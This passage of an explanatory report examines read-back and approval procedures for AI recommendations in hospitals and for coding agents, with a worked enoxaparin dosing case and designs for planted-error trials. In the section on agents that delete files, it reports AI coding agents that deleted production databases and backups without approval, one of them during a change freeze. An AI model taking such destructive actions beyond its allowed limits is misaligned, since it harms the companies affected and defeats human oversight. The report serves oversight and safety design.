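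The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. It is also weaker evidence against primed checks than it first appears, because it compared them with only 231 doses that had no complete check, and the confidence interval includes a 35% reduction in the odds of an error.

Under the policy, nurses could decide whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they chose to check 416. Errors were significantly less common in those 416 (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps people look harder when they have their own reason to check. But careful nurses may both check more often and make fewer errors anyway. The two confidence intervals overlap so much that voluntary checks may be no better than required ones.

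In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of 14 studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how double-checks go wrong. Nurses may come to do the check automatically, each may leave the responsibility to the other, and junior nurses may hesitate to question how a senior colleague prepared a medication. But Zhao and colleagues mainly blame working conditions, such as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. They want hospitals to redesign the work and require double-checks mainly in riskier situations.

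This is also an argument about poor implementation, and it is plausible, since a nurse can't do an independent check if nobody is free to help. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems have all increased how often nurses double-check. But nurses who check more often don't necessarily check better, and Zhao and colleagues describe the evaluations of these measures as limited and inconsistent.

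People can also catch errors without completing the formal check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid in a room with planted hazards. They performed a median of one of the seven double-check items, yet they noticed or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards. They missed some hazards much more often than others, and only 55% noticed a documented allergy.

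A read-back of AI advice is a primed check, because the doctor sees the program's answer before saying anything. A colleague who hears that answer is primed too. Asking the doctor to record a dose before seeing the program's answer would make the check independent, although judging first did not stop physicians from giving up correct answers in the heart-sound experiment. An easier compromise is to keep one part of the check independent, for example by having the colleague look up the kidney result before the doctor reads out the recommendation.

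### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Many coding agents stop to ask for the user's approval before certain actions. These prompts are the closest widely used equivalent of the locked "accept" button.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or deleting personal documents. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

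User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for an informed decision. A few reports involved both. Users could face hundreds of prompts in a session if they left them on, and many preferred to switch them off.

The developers who switched off the prompts had stopped pretending to check, so their behavior wasn't quite ritual. Doctors couldn't switch off a locked button, so a doctor who was equally tired of it would be more likely to recite the words without thinking. The hospital's records would then look much better than the developers' settings, even if both groups checked the same amount.

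The 31 uninformative prompts are a different problem, because reading them more carefully wouldn't have helped. A prompt might ask the user to approve the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The user can read every word and still not know which files will change. The gentamicin recommendation has the same flaw if the screen shows "normal kidney function" without the date of the test.

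Zhong and colleagues collected only reports of problems, so their numbers don't show how often approval prompts work. A user who reads a prompt and stops a harmful command has little reason to file a report. The agents' own mistakes also contributed to 168 of the reports, and gaps in the software's safeguards to 218, both more than user review did.

Their solution is a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, and interrupts only for sensitive actions such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, it required fewer decisions from the user, and the agents succeeded as often as before. Having fewer decisions may leave people with more attention for each one, but this result doesn't show that they decide more carefully.

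### Careful reviewers and quick approvals

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type without close review.

The developers may be less careless than that figure suggests. For any single type of action, the share ranged from 21% to 36%, and it was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files. Quick approval can also be reasonable when an action is familiar or harmless. But people may not like to admit carelessness, even in an anonymous survey.

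Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote did not seem to be much more careful when approving the agents' actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. So a hospital shouldn't assume that its most conscientious doctors will take read-back seriously.

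Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents didn't review actions more closely either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some developers may watch the agent work and interrupt it when necessary, instead of studying each prompt. If so, approving prompts has become a ritual for these developers, but they still check the agent's work in another way.

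Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly which lines of code changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Perhaps people check more when they have something specific to look at, but careful people may also be more likely to open a diff.

Approving changes automatically may also leave people knowing less about what they approved. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment in which computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses, then took a test of how well they understood their own code. Of the 27 who used a coding agent, six had at some point accepted changes automatically, by sending another request without reviewing the last edit. They averaged 61.5% on the test, compared with 77.7% for the seven who had at some point accepted changes file by file.

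This comparison is only exploratory. The groups overlap because many students reviewed changes in more than one way. Those who accepted changes file by file had also scored higher on a web programming test before they started (71.4% compared with 60.3%), which could explain much of the gap. The researchers measured understanding, not whether students caught errors.

### Signs that a read-back has become ritual

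A hospital that recorded read-backs could look for signs that doctors had stopped thinking about them. Every sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it suggests ritual | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording every time | The doctor is reciting a formula | The hospital asked for standard wording, which prevents mishearing |
| The same duration for easy and hard cases | The doctor spends no extra time on difficult advice | The doctor checked the chart before starting to speak |
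| Speech begins before the doctor could have read the text | The doctor is reading aloud without having considered the advice | The doctor had already seen the advice, or knows the patient well |
| No challenges for a long time | The doctor approves everything | The advice was right |

Identical wording means little for a drug name or dose, which the doctor is supposed to repeat exactly. Identical reasons are more suspicious, like the student's "Not really necessary" for all four flawed suggestions in the experiment by Tao and colleagues. But ten patients with the same infection may need the same drug for the same reason.

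A hospital would have to record more than speech to interpret the timing of a read-back. Reading a 40-word recommendation at four words a second takes ten seconds, so a doctor who starts speaking after two seconds has probably not read it all. But the quick start would be harmless if the doctor had just spent a minute looking at the patient's blood results. The hospital could measure the time from when the advice appears to when the doctor accepts it, and note whether the doctor opened the relevant part of the chart. Those records still wouldn't show whether the doctor had learned the result on the ward round.

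Whether a long period without challenges suggests carelessness depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose again that a doctor catches 24% of wrong recommendations and, to keep the calculation simple, never objects to a right one. If 10% of the advice is wrong, the chance that this doctor goes 200 read-backs without a challenge is less than 1%. If 1% is wrong, the chance is about 62%, and the chance of going 1,200 read-backs without a challenge is still about 6%. As the AI improves, a lack of challenges becomes weaker evidence of carelessness, and the hospital would have to plant known errors to find out whether the doctor was still checking.

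Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with their survey, because some people click through questions without reading them. They first excluded 251 responses just for being too fast, and accept that some of those may have been genuine. They then looked for suspicious patterns in the rest, such as the same rating for every item, examined 38 responses by hand, and removed only seven. A hospital that disciplined every doctor its software flagged would probably punish many who had done nothing wrong. The others would soon learn to avoid being flagged by waiting ten seconds and changing a word or two.

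## A read-back procedure for AI recommendations, worked through

A hospital could combine these choices into a seven-step procedure, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Select the case. The hospital decides in advance which recommendations need a read-back.
2. Open the source record, meaning the patient's chart and not the AI's summary of it.
3. State the patient and the proposed action, and mention that an AI proposed it.
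4. State the decisive input, with its date, reading it from the record and not from the AI's text.
5. Name one finding that would make the advice wrong, and look for it.
6. Give a listener the chance to challenge.
7. Accept the advice, change it or stop.

Mentioning the AI matters because a colleague who hears only "80 mg twice a day" may assume the doctor worked out the dose. In *The AI Colleague*, Yuh, Cho and Lee (2026) use the term "provenance awareness" for knowing when a machine produced something. They argue that a team needs this awareness because the source affects how the output is likely to fail and how much checking it needs.

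The doctor should also have to do the same work whether they accept or reject the advice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a thyroid lump that looks harmless to the doctor but that an AI flags as probable cancer. To overrule the AI, the doctor has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

### A dose of enoxaparin

Suppose an 80 kg patient is in hospital with a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg and is about to start warfarin tablets. An AI proposes injections of enoxaparin, which stops clots from growing, at 1 mg/kg (80 mg) twice a day. It adds "kidney function adequate", based on a result from three days ago. This morning the patient's creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys clear of a waste product each minute, was 22 mL/min.

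Sanofi-Aventis' *Lovenox Injection*, the label for the brand-name drug, lists 1 mg/kg every 12 hours as a standard treatment dose. Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection* (2026), the current US label for the unbranded version, reduces this to 1 mg/kg *once* a day when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. This patient should therefore get 80 mg a day, not the 160 mg the AI proposed.

The lower dose makes up for slower clearance. In patients with severe kidney impairment, exposure to the drug was 65% higher on average after repeated daily doses of 40 mg. If the same is true of treatment doses, this patient's exposure would be about 1.65 times the usual level with two injections a day and about 0.83 times with one. Too much enoxaparin can cause serious bleeding.

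Only the frequency is wrong. The error is easy to miss because 80 mg is the right amount for each injection, and Sanofi-Aventis sells a syringe that holds exactly that.

| | Verbatim read-back | Source-based read-back |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | "Enoxaparin, 80 mg, twice a day" | "The AI proposes enoxaparin, 80 mg, twice a day" |
| Decisive input | "Kidney function adequate" (from the AI's text) | "Creatinine clearance two-two, six o'clock this morning" (from the chart) |
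| What would make it wrong | Not asked | "A clearance below 30" |
| Outcome | The doctor accepts 160 mg a day | The doctor changes it to 80 mg once a day |

The source-based version works only if the doctor knows the limit of 30 or can see it. Otherwise they might read out "two-two" and carry on. The hospital could display the rule from the official label beside the result, so the doctor can compare the two numbers without having to remember the limit.

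Naming a finding that would make the advice wrong is probably the easiest step to fake, because a doctor in a hurry can say "an allergy" every time. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, recommend designing forms to draw out clinical detail and discourage stock answers. For this drug, the form could include the question "What creatinine clearance would change the dose?"

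As with the gentamicin dose, an automatic check could catch this error. Enoxaparin makes a good example because anyone can look up the right answer. The procedure would be more useful when nobody has written a rule, or when the decisive fact is in a nurse's note that the software can't interpret reliably.

### Evidence from orders for the wrong patient

The closest evidence from everyday hospital work is about a simpler mistake, entering an order in the wrong patient's record. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a randomised trial by Adelman and colleagues with three groups of clinicians. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and clicked once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened. The third group did neither.

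The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing reduced them by 41%. The odds were therefore about 30% lower with typing than with the click, which supports making people produce a fact instead of approving one on the screen.

But these clinicians already had a patient in mind, so typing that patient's details could show them that they had opened someone else's record. A doctor reading an AI's recommended dose usually has no other dose in mind to compare it with. The trial also counted as errors only orders that a clinician had cancelled and then placed for another patient, so it missed errors that nobody noticed.

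*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports 35% fewer near misses after one department introduced a similar typing step. That project lasted eight weeks, probably too short to show whether staff would eventually type the details without thinking.

### An error that neither read-back reveals

Now suppose that two months ago another hospital gave the same patient heparin, and she developed heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, an immune reaction that lowers platelet counts and can cause dangerous clots. Enoxaparin is a type of heparin, and Sanofi-Aventis warns against giving it to anyone who has had this reaction in the past 100 days. The other hospital's notes never reached this one.

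A verbatim read-back would miss the problem, and so would the source-based one. The doctor would read out the kidney result, correctly change the dose to once a day, and then give the patient a drug she shouldn't have at any dose. The doctor might even feel more confident about the corrected order after catching one error.

Even if the doctor happened to name this reaction as the finding that would make the advice wrong, they would find no record of it in the chart. They would need to ask the patient whether she had ever had heparin and what happened, or get the other hospital's records. The hospital could add that question to the read-back for enoxaparin, but it can add questions only for gaps somebody has thought of.

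### When the listener disagrees

Suppose a pharmacist is listening and the doctor, after reading out the patient's clearance of 22, still wants to give two injections a day. The pharmacist says, "Her clearance is below 30, so she should have it once a day." The doctor replies that the AI has already taken her kidneys into account.

TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork training programme from AHRQ, has a *two-challenge rule* for this situation. A team member whose concern gets no satisfactory answer has to raise it at least twice. If that doesn't resolve it, they go to a supervisor and, if necessary, further up the chain of command, and tell the whole team they have asked for help. The person they challenge must acknowledge the concern. Anyone who discovers an essential safety breach can also "stop the line", which halts work until the team has resolved the problem.

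The pharmacist would therefore repeat the objection and point to the result and the label. If the doctor still disagreed, the pharmacist would call the consultant, and nobody would give the second daily injection in the meantime. The first injection could go ahead, because both schedules begin with 80 mg. The doctor shouldn't be able to settle the disagreement by asking the AI again, since it may still be using the old result.

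Yuh and colleagues want to extend the two-challenge rule to AI, so that questioning an algorithm's output becomes as routine and safe as questioning a senior colleague's plan. That standard may be too low, because junior staff in the obstetric simulations mostly just hinted at their seniors' errors. A listener should therefore start with a plain statement, such as "the clearance is 22", because a vague question like "are you happy with that dose?" is easy to dismiss.

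AHRQ advises using the rule only when the risk of harm is high. People would soon stop listening to a pharmacist who went to the consultant over every small disagreement.

### An agent that asks to delete files

The same steps can apply to software. Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a folder called "old-uploads" and describes it as unused test data. A reviewer who reads that description back learns nothing about the folder. Under the source-based procedure, the reviewer has to open the folder and state what the company would lose: "4,200 customer invoices, the newest from this morning. The last separate backup is from Sunday, so we'd lose everything since then." A reviewer who knows this is unlikely to approve the request.

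The reviewer should also say where the backup is, not just that one exists, because the command that deletes a database may also delete its backups. In April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had run into mismatched login details in a test environment. It then used an access token with broad permissions to delete the database and its volume-level backups with a single command. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the company was offline for 30 hours.

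However, a read-back could have helped PocketOS only if something had forced the agent to wait for one, because the agent went ahead without asking anybody. Fortune (2025) reported that a Replit agent also acted without asking when it wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. A company therefore needs to limit what an agent can do by itself before it works on how people approve requests.

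It should also make deletion reversible where it can, for example by moving files to a holding area for 30 days. The reviewer might not know that another program reads the "old-uploads" folder once a month. With a holding area, somebody could restore the files when that program failed.

### What the procedure costs

If a doctor receives 60 recommendations a day and takes 30 seconds to read back each one, the procedure would take 30 minutes a day. Reading back only one in ten would take three minutes. If a colleague listens each time, the total staff time would double to an hour for all 60 recommendations, or six minutes for one in ten.

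The assumed thirty seconds may be optimistic. It is enough time to open the chart and speak, but not to find a colleague or resolve a disagreement. The nurses' double-checks at the children's hospital averaged 6.4 minutes each, and at that rate six checks a day would take about 38 minutes.

The choice of cases affects how much the hospital benefits from the time spent. Suppose that six of the 60 recommendations are wrong and that the procedure helps the doctor catch an extra 20% of the wrong ones it covers. Both figures are invented.

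| Recommendations read back | Wrong ones among them | Extra errors caught per day | Minutes per day | Minutes per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 6 | 1.2 | 30 | 25 |
| Six chosen at random | 0.6 | 0.12 | 3 | 25 |
| Six chosen well | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 7.5 |

Reading back six recommendations chosen at random saves time but catches no more errors per minute than reading back all 60. If the doctor chooses the six well, she catches more errors per minute, although still fewer in total than by reading back everything. That may be worthwhile if the two wrong recommendations among the six are the ones most likely to kill someone. Doctors may also take the procedure more seriously when they do it six times a day instead of 60.

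Some components don't need to be spoken. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers about 2.6 million orders for 71,851 patients. Clinicians placed significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph, which took them no extra time. The study was not randomised, so patients with photographs may have differed in other ways. But a hospital could reasonably use photographs as the main check on identity and spend most of the 30 seconds on the kidney result.

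### Choosing which cases need it

Pan and colleagues suggest four criteria for deciding how much checking an AI recommendation needs: how badly an error could hurt the patient, how urgent and hard to reverse the action is, how much uncertainty or disagreement there is, and whether bias in the AI could affect the decision. They would reserve mandatory pauses for high-risk decisions. They also want hospitals to identify in advance the types of decision that bias could affect, because a doctor can seldom see it in a single case.

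Enoxaparin qualifies for a read-back on severity, since bleeding can be fatal, and an injection can't be taken back. It would not qualify on uncertainty, because the AI's output included no sign of doubt and nobody had disagreed with it yet. A hospital that required read-backs only when the output showed uncertainty would not require one here.

The hospital should also trigger the read-back by drug ("every treatment dose of enoxaparin") rather than only for patients with poor kidney function, so that the trigger doesn't depend on data that might be wrong. A kidney-function trigger would miss this patient if it used the same three-day-old result as the AI, because that result shows adequate function. Triggering by drug will select many patients whose dose is fine, so the hospital would need a short list of drugs to keep read-backs near one recommendation in ten.

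*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues that human oversight is most meaningful before an irreversible or high-consequence action, and less so as a nominal review at the end. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a plan for using AI agents in kidney care, would let an agent do low-risk work, such as spotting missing tests, by itself. Other actions would need a clinician's confirmation or go to someone more senior, depending on the risk.

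Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, make a similar distinction. They divide clinical AI into five levels, from A0, which only supplies information, to A4, which manages care and adapts as it goes. At A1 the AI gives advice. At A2 it prepares a ready-to-send order, but a clinician must give "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" before it goes out. From A3 upwards, the AI can act within set limits without a person approving each case.

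The procedure fits best at A2. At A1, the doctor still has to write the order and may notice the dose while doing so. At A2, the doctor can approve the order with one click. That click would be explicit, and it would be case-specific as long as the doctor couldn't approve 20 orders at once, but it wouldn't show that the doctor was informed. Reading the kidney result from the chart would be better evidence of that, though not proof.

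Neither set of proposals comes with evidence that it makes patients safer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is untested and that too many checks could cause delays and alert fatigue. The two proposals also share two authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Toro-Tobon objects that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can't reliably catch an AI's mistakes, and this applies to both proposals. Restricting the procedure to a few cases reduces the burden on clinicians, but they would still miss some errors.

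### Emergencies, working alone and speaking aloud

A check is more valuable in an emergency because the treatment is often dangerous and hard to undo, but there is less time for it. Pan and colleagues would allow a quick confirmation with clear roles or, if even that would take too long, immediate action followed by a documented review. During a cardiac arrest, the leader could state the drug and dose, let the team respond, and leave the chart for later, whereas a patient with a clot in the leg can nearly always wait 30 seconds for the check.

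Pan and colleagues also warn that staff may use an emergency exemption too often or too rarely. The hospital should define what counts as an emergency and review how often each department uses the exemption. If staff on a quiet ward skip half their read-backs as emergencies, the trigger is probably too broad or the procedure too slow.

A doctor working alone at night can still complete every step except the challenge. For the most dangerous drugs, the hospital could require a call to a pharmacist, who should open the chart before hearing the AI's proposal. For other drugs, the doctor could type the kidney result and its date, and software could compare them with the record. This would catch a doctor who copied "adequate" from the AI's text, but it would miss one who typed the correct result, 22, without knowing what it meant for the dose.

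A doctor working alone has nobody listening, so there is little reason to insist on speech. Typing is at least as well supported, because the clinicians in the wrong-patient trial typed, and so did the students who accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to give reasons.

Typing also avoids several problems with speaking aloud. On a noisy ward, a colleague can mishear a number even when the doctor says it digit by digit. In a shared room, other patients may overhear a name and a diagnosis. The doctor could step away from the bed, or type the patient's initials, gender and age as in the trial. A hospital that uses microphones would have to protect the recordings, or delete them once the software has extracted the result and its date.

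Speech recognition may also work less well for doctors with some accents or speech impairments. If a misheard word keeps the "accept" button locked, those doctors will spend longer on every read-back, and the records may make them look careless. Every doctor should be able to type the answer from the start instead of speaking it.

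## Testing whether the procedure catches errors

If the "accept" button stays locked until the doctor finishes the read-back, every accepted recommendation will have been read back. The hospital will report 100% completion however many wrong recommendations its doctors catch, because completion only shows that they followed the procedure. To measure how many errors they catch, the hospital has to know which recommendations were wrong.

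Managers who track only how often code is reviewed can miss a fall in how much reviewers comment. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed code changes in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Where they detected no use of AI, somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes, both in early 2024 and in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Reviewers may have had less to object to, and contributors were submitting far more code.

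Speed and confidence are also poor measures of whether people catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an AI agent's work with a redesigned display found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed defects that their generic checks could not expose.

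Few studies have objectively measured both overreliance and underreliance on AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, started with 729 search results and found 22 such studies, 20 of them with novices. Steps meant to improve people's reliance on AI helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. A hospital therefore can't assume that a sensible-looking step will help its doctors.

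### Why the errors have to be planted

If a hospital plants errors in the recommendations, it knows the right answers in advance and can count how many errors a doctor misses. In ordinary work, nobody has a list of the wrong recommendations a doctor accepted, so a 5% rejection rate could mean the doctor is catching most of the errors or turning down good advice.

The test also has to count objections to correct advice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a tool that objected to every sentence might have scored higher. Every tool missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A hospital should plant omissions as well, such as a missing allergy warning.

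*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes testing the whole system by measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. That is the right figure for judging how safe patients are, but it is less useful for judging a read-back, because a good automatic check could stop nearly every error and hide that the doctors had stopped looking. The hospital should record what the doctor does before anyone or anything else steps in.

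### Experts who saw altered AI scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test people with relevant expertise. Twelve experts with teaching experience each rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, recorded how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the alterations.

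The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, the largest possible on this scale.

The experts rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Their reluctance was mostly harmless when the score was wrong, because they had judged first and could keep a sound rating if they distrusted the AI. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, physicians gave up correct answers. A doctor who sees only the AI's dose has no earlier judgment to keep, so doubting the dose protects the patient only if the doctor changes it. A trial of read-back should therefore measure what doctors order, not how much they say they agree with the AI.

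Teaching quality is also partly a matter of taste, and the experts' first ratings agreed only moderately. One researcher decided the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments, although other ways of setting them barely changed the main detection result. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video itself, discarding eight of the original 34. An outdated kidney result would not meet that criterion, so doctors might catch fewer errors of that kind.

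### Suspicion or better judgement

Gaube and colleagues recommend treating the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task. The usual measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Somebody who objects at random has equal catch and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero. The experts who rated the videos had a catch rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so their d′ is z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 − (−1.28), or about 1.13.

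The table compares them with two invented read-backs. The last two columns show what each pair of rates would mean for 500 recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 22 | 45 |
| Read-back that makes people suspicious | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 30 | 90 |
| Read-back that improves judgement | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 30 | 45 |

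A hospital that counted only the errors people caught would rate the two read-backs equally. But people using the first are just more willing to object, and are no better than the experts were at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

The procedure could still be worth using. It catches eight more errors but raises 45 more false alarms, and if a false alarm takes a one-minute phone call to resolve while a missed error destroys a patient's kidneys, the hospital should accept the extra false alarms. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and d′ measures neither. If d′ is low, though, the hospital might get the same result more easily by asking doctors to object more often.

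The formula assumes that people's doubts about right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width. Checking the EduPanel figure against the whole agreement scale, instead of a single cut-off, gives a similar result. A planted error received less agreement than a correct score 77% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.04. The formula cannot give a usable score for a doctor who catches all or none of the planted errors, because z is then infinite. Researchers would need to adjust those scores slightly or fit one statistical model to everybody's answers.

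### A trial of four procedures

No published trial appears to have compared these procedures, but one would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would randomly assign doctors to four groups and give them all the same recommendations and access to patients' charts.

| Group | Before accepting, the doctor… |
|---|---|
| Silent acceptance | Reads the recommendation |
| Verbatim read-back | Repeats the words on the screen aloud |
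| Source-based restatement | Reads the newest kidney result and its date from the chart, then restates the advice |
| Judging first | Records a dose before seeing the AI's |

The source-based group might do better only because its procedure takes longer. To control for this, the "accept" button would stay locked for the same minimum time in every group, including the silent one. A small pilot could show how long the slowest procedure usually takes. The researchers should still record the time each doctor spends, because some will go past the minimum and others will wait it out without checking the recommendation.

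Even with equal time, the source-based group both opens the chart and speaks, so its success wouldn't show which of the two mattered. A fifth group could see the newest kidney result beside the recommendation without reading anything aloud. If that group caught as many errors, the hospital could improve the display instead of using read-backs.

Each case should have two versions, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice, and half of each group should see each version. Otherwise, people might object to a case because it looks odd, whether or not the advice is wrong. Pharmacists who don't know the study's aims should also check the planted errors beforehand to make sure that none is a defensible dose.

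The trial should last at least eight weeks, because a single session can't show whether doctors start doing the check without thinking. A doctor who handles six selected recommendations a shift would see 240 in 40 shifts. If ten contained planted errors, the planted error rate would be about 4%, whereas Dong and colleagues altered 28% of the AI scores. The lower rate better tests whether doctors keep looking for errors when they rarely find any.

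Besides counting catches and false alarms, the researchers would compare results from the early weeks with those from the late ones. A source-based read-back that catches 60% of errors at the start and 40% by the end may be a worse choice than a display that catches 50% throughout.

### How many planted errors the trial needs

Suppose doctors catch 40% of planted errors with silent acceptance, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. If every planted error were an independent test, the number needed in each group would be

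n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets, and the 0.5 is the average of the two catch rates.

But ten planted errors shown to one doctor are not ten independent tests, because careful doctors tend to catch more of them than careless ones. If results from the same doctor correlate at 0.1, the researchers have to multiply the number of planted errors by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. That raises the requirement from 97 to about 185 planted errors, or 19 doctors, in each group, and detecting a smaller improvement would take far more.

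| Catch rates to tell apart | Planted errors per group, if independent | With ten per doctor | Doctors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 97 | 185 | 19 |
| 24% and 38% | 171 | 325 | 33 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 | 738 | 74 |

The middle row uses the rates from the three-factor model, in which a read-back improved only the doctors' attention. Even that optimistic case needs 132 doctors across four groups.

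Comparing three procedures with silent acceptance further raises the number of doctors needed, because it creates three chances of a false positive. If the researchers divide the 5% risk by three, the first row rises from 19 doctors per group to 25. Measuring decay also requires more doctors. With 19 per group, each half of the trial would contain only 95 planted errors per group, about enough to detect a fall from 60% to 40% but not a smaller one.

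### Planting errors in live care

The first trials should use written cases and simulated records, which put no patient at risk. Doctors in these trials know they are being watched, though, and people close the loop more often in simulations than at work. Only a test on the ward would show what happens in routine practice, but it would mean giving doctors false advice about real patients.

If 76 doctors each saw ten planted errors, they would see 760. If they accepted half, they would place 380 wrong orders, and a pharmacist who stopped 99% of those would still miss about four. Human checking is therefore not enough. The software would have to prevent planted orders from being carried out, tell the doctor about the test as soon as the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and replace the false recommendation with the right one. It would also have to remove the false text from the record,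 where a colleague or another AI program might later rely on it.

Even then, the test would delay a real patient's treatment, so the hospital should exclude emergencies. Repeated planted errors could also do lasting damage by teaching doctors to dismiss real errors as tests.

Doctors should agree in advance to receive some false recommendations, without being told which or when. Knowing this will probably make them more careful than usual, but it should affect all the groups, so the comparison between procedures would still be informative. An ethics committee would have to decide what to tell patients.

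The hospital shouldn't use the results to rank or discipline doctors. A doctor who catches 60% of errors in the long run will catch four or fewer out of ten about one time in six by chance.

A hospital could avoid deception by testing the procedure on the AI's real mistakes, which are the ones that matter, instead of inventing errors. Pharmacists would review accepted and rejected recommendations afterwards to find the mistakes. But if 1% of the advice is wrong, they would have to review about 9,700 recommendations to encounter 97 wrong ones, and they would miss some of those.

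### Examining the people who approve AI research

Another way to test engagement is to question people about what they have approved. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed doing this at the companies that build the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code. They call the method a comprehension audit.

An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. As in the oral defence of a thesis, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can't use AI to produce their answers. The auditor repeats the answers to confirm understanding, which is a read-back in the ordinary sense, then asks follow-up questions.

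The auditor expects a deep understanding of the design, the software and the process, and reasonable familiarity with the findings. Nobody has to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the field understands. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until its staff have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the team can lose its authority to release anything.

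Checking a sample can reveal a widespread problem. If staff would fail on a quarter of the company's work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Estimating the failure rate with any precision would take more.

Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to judge what people understood when they approved the work, so rehearsed answers and last-minute study don't count. Individuals face no discipline, which gives them less reason to bluff. An auditor may still find it hard to tell good preparation from good memory. Nobody has yet tried the method in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature.

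The audits also differ from planted-error tests because they measure how well people explain their work, not whether they catch faults. Someone may explain a sound piece of work very well and still overlook a fault in the next one. Audits appeal to hospitals because they can question a doctor about an enoxaparin order from that morning without giving any false advice. A doctor who can't say why the patient gets it once a day probably didn't check the kidney result, but a good answer doesn't show that the doctor checked, since they may just know the drug.

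### What European law requires

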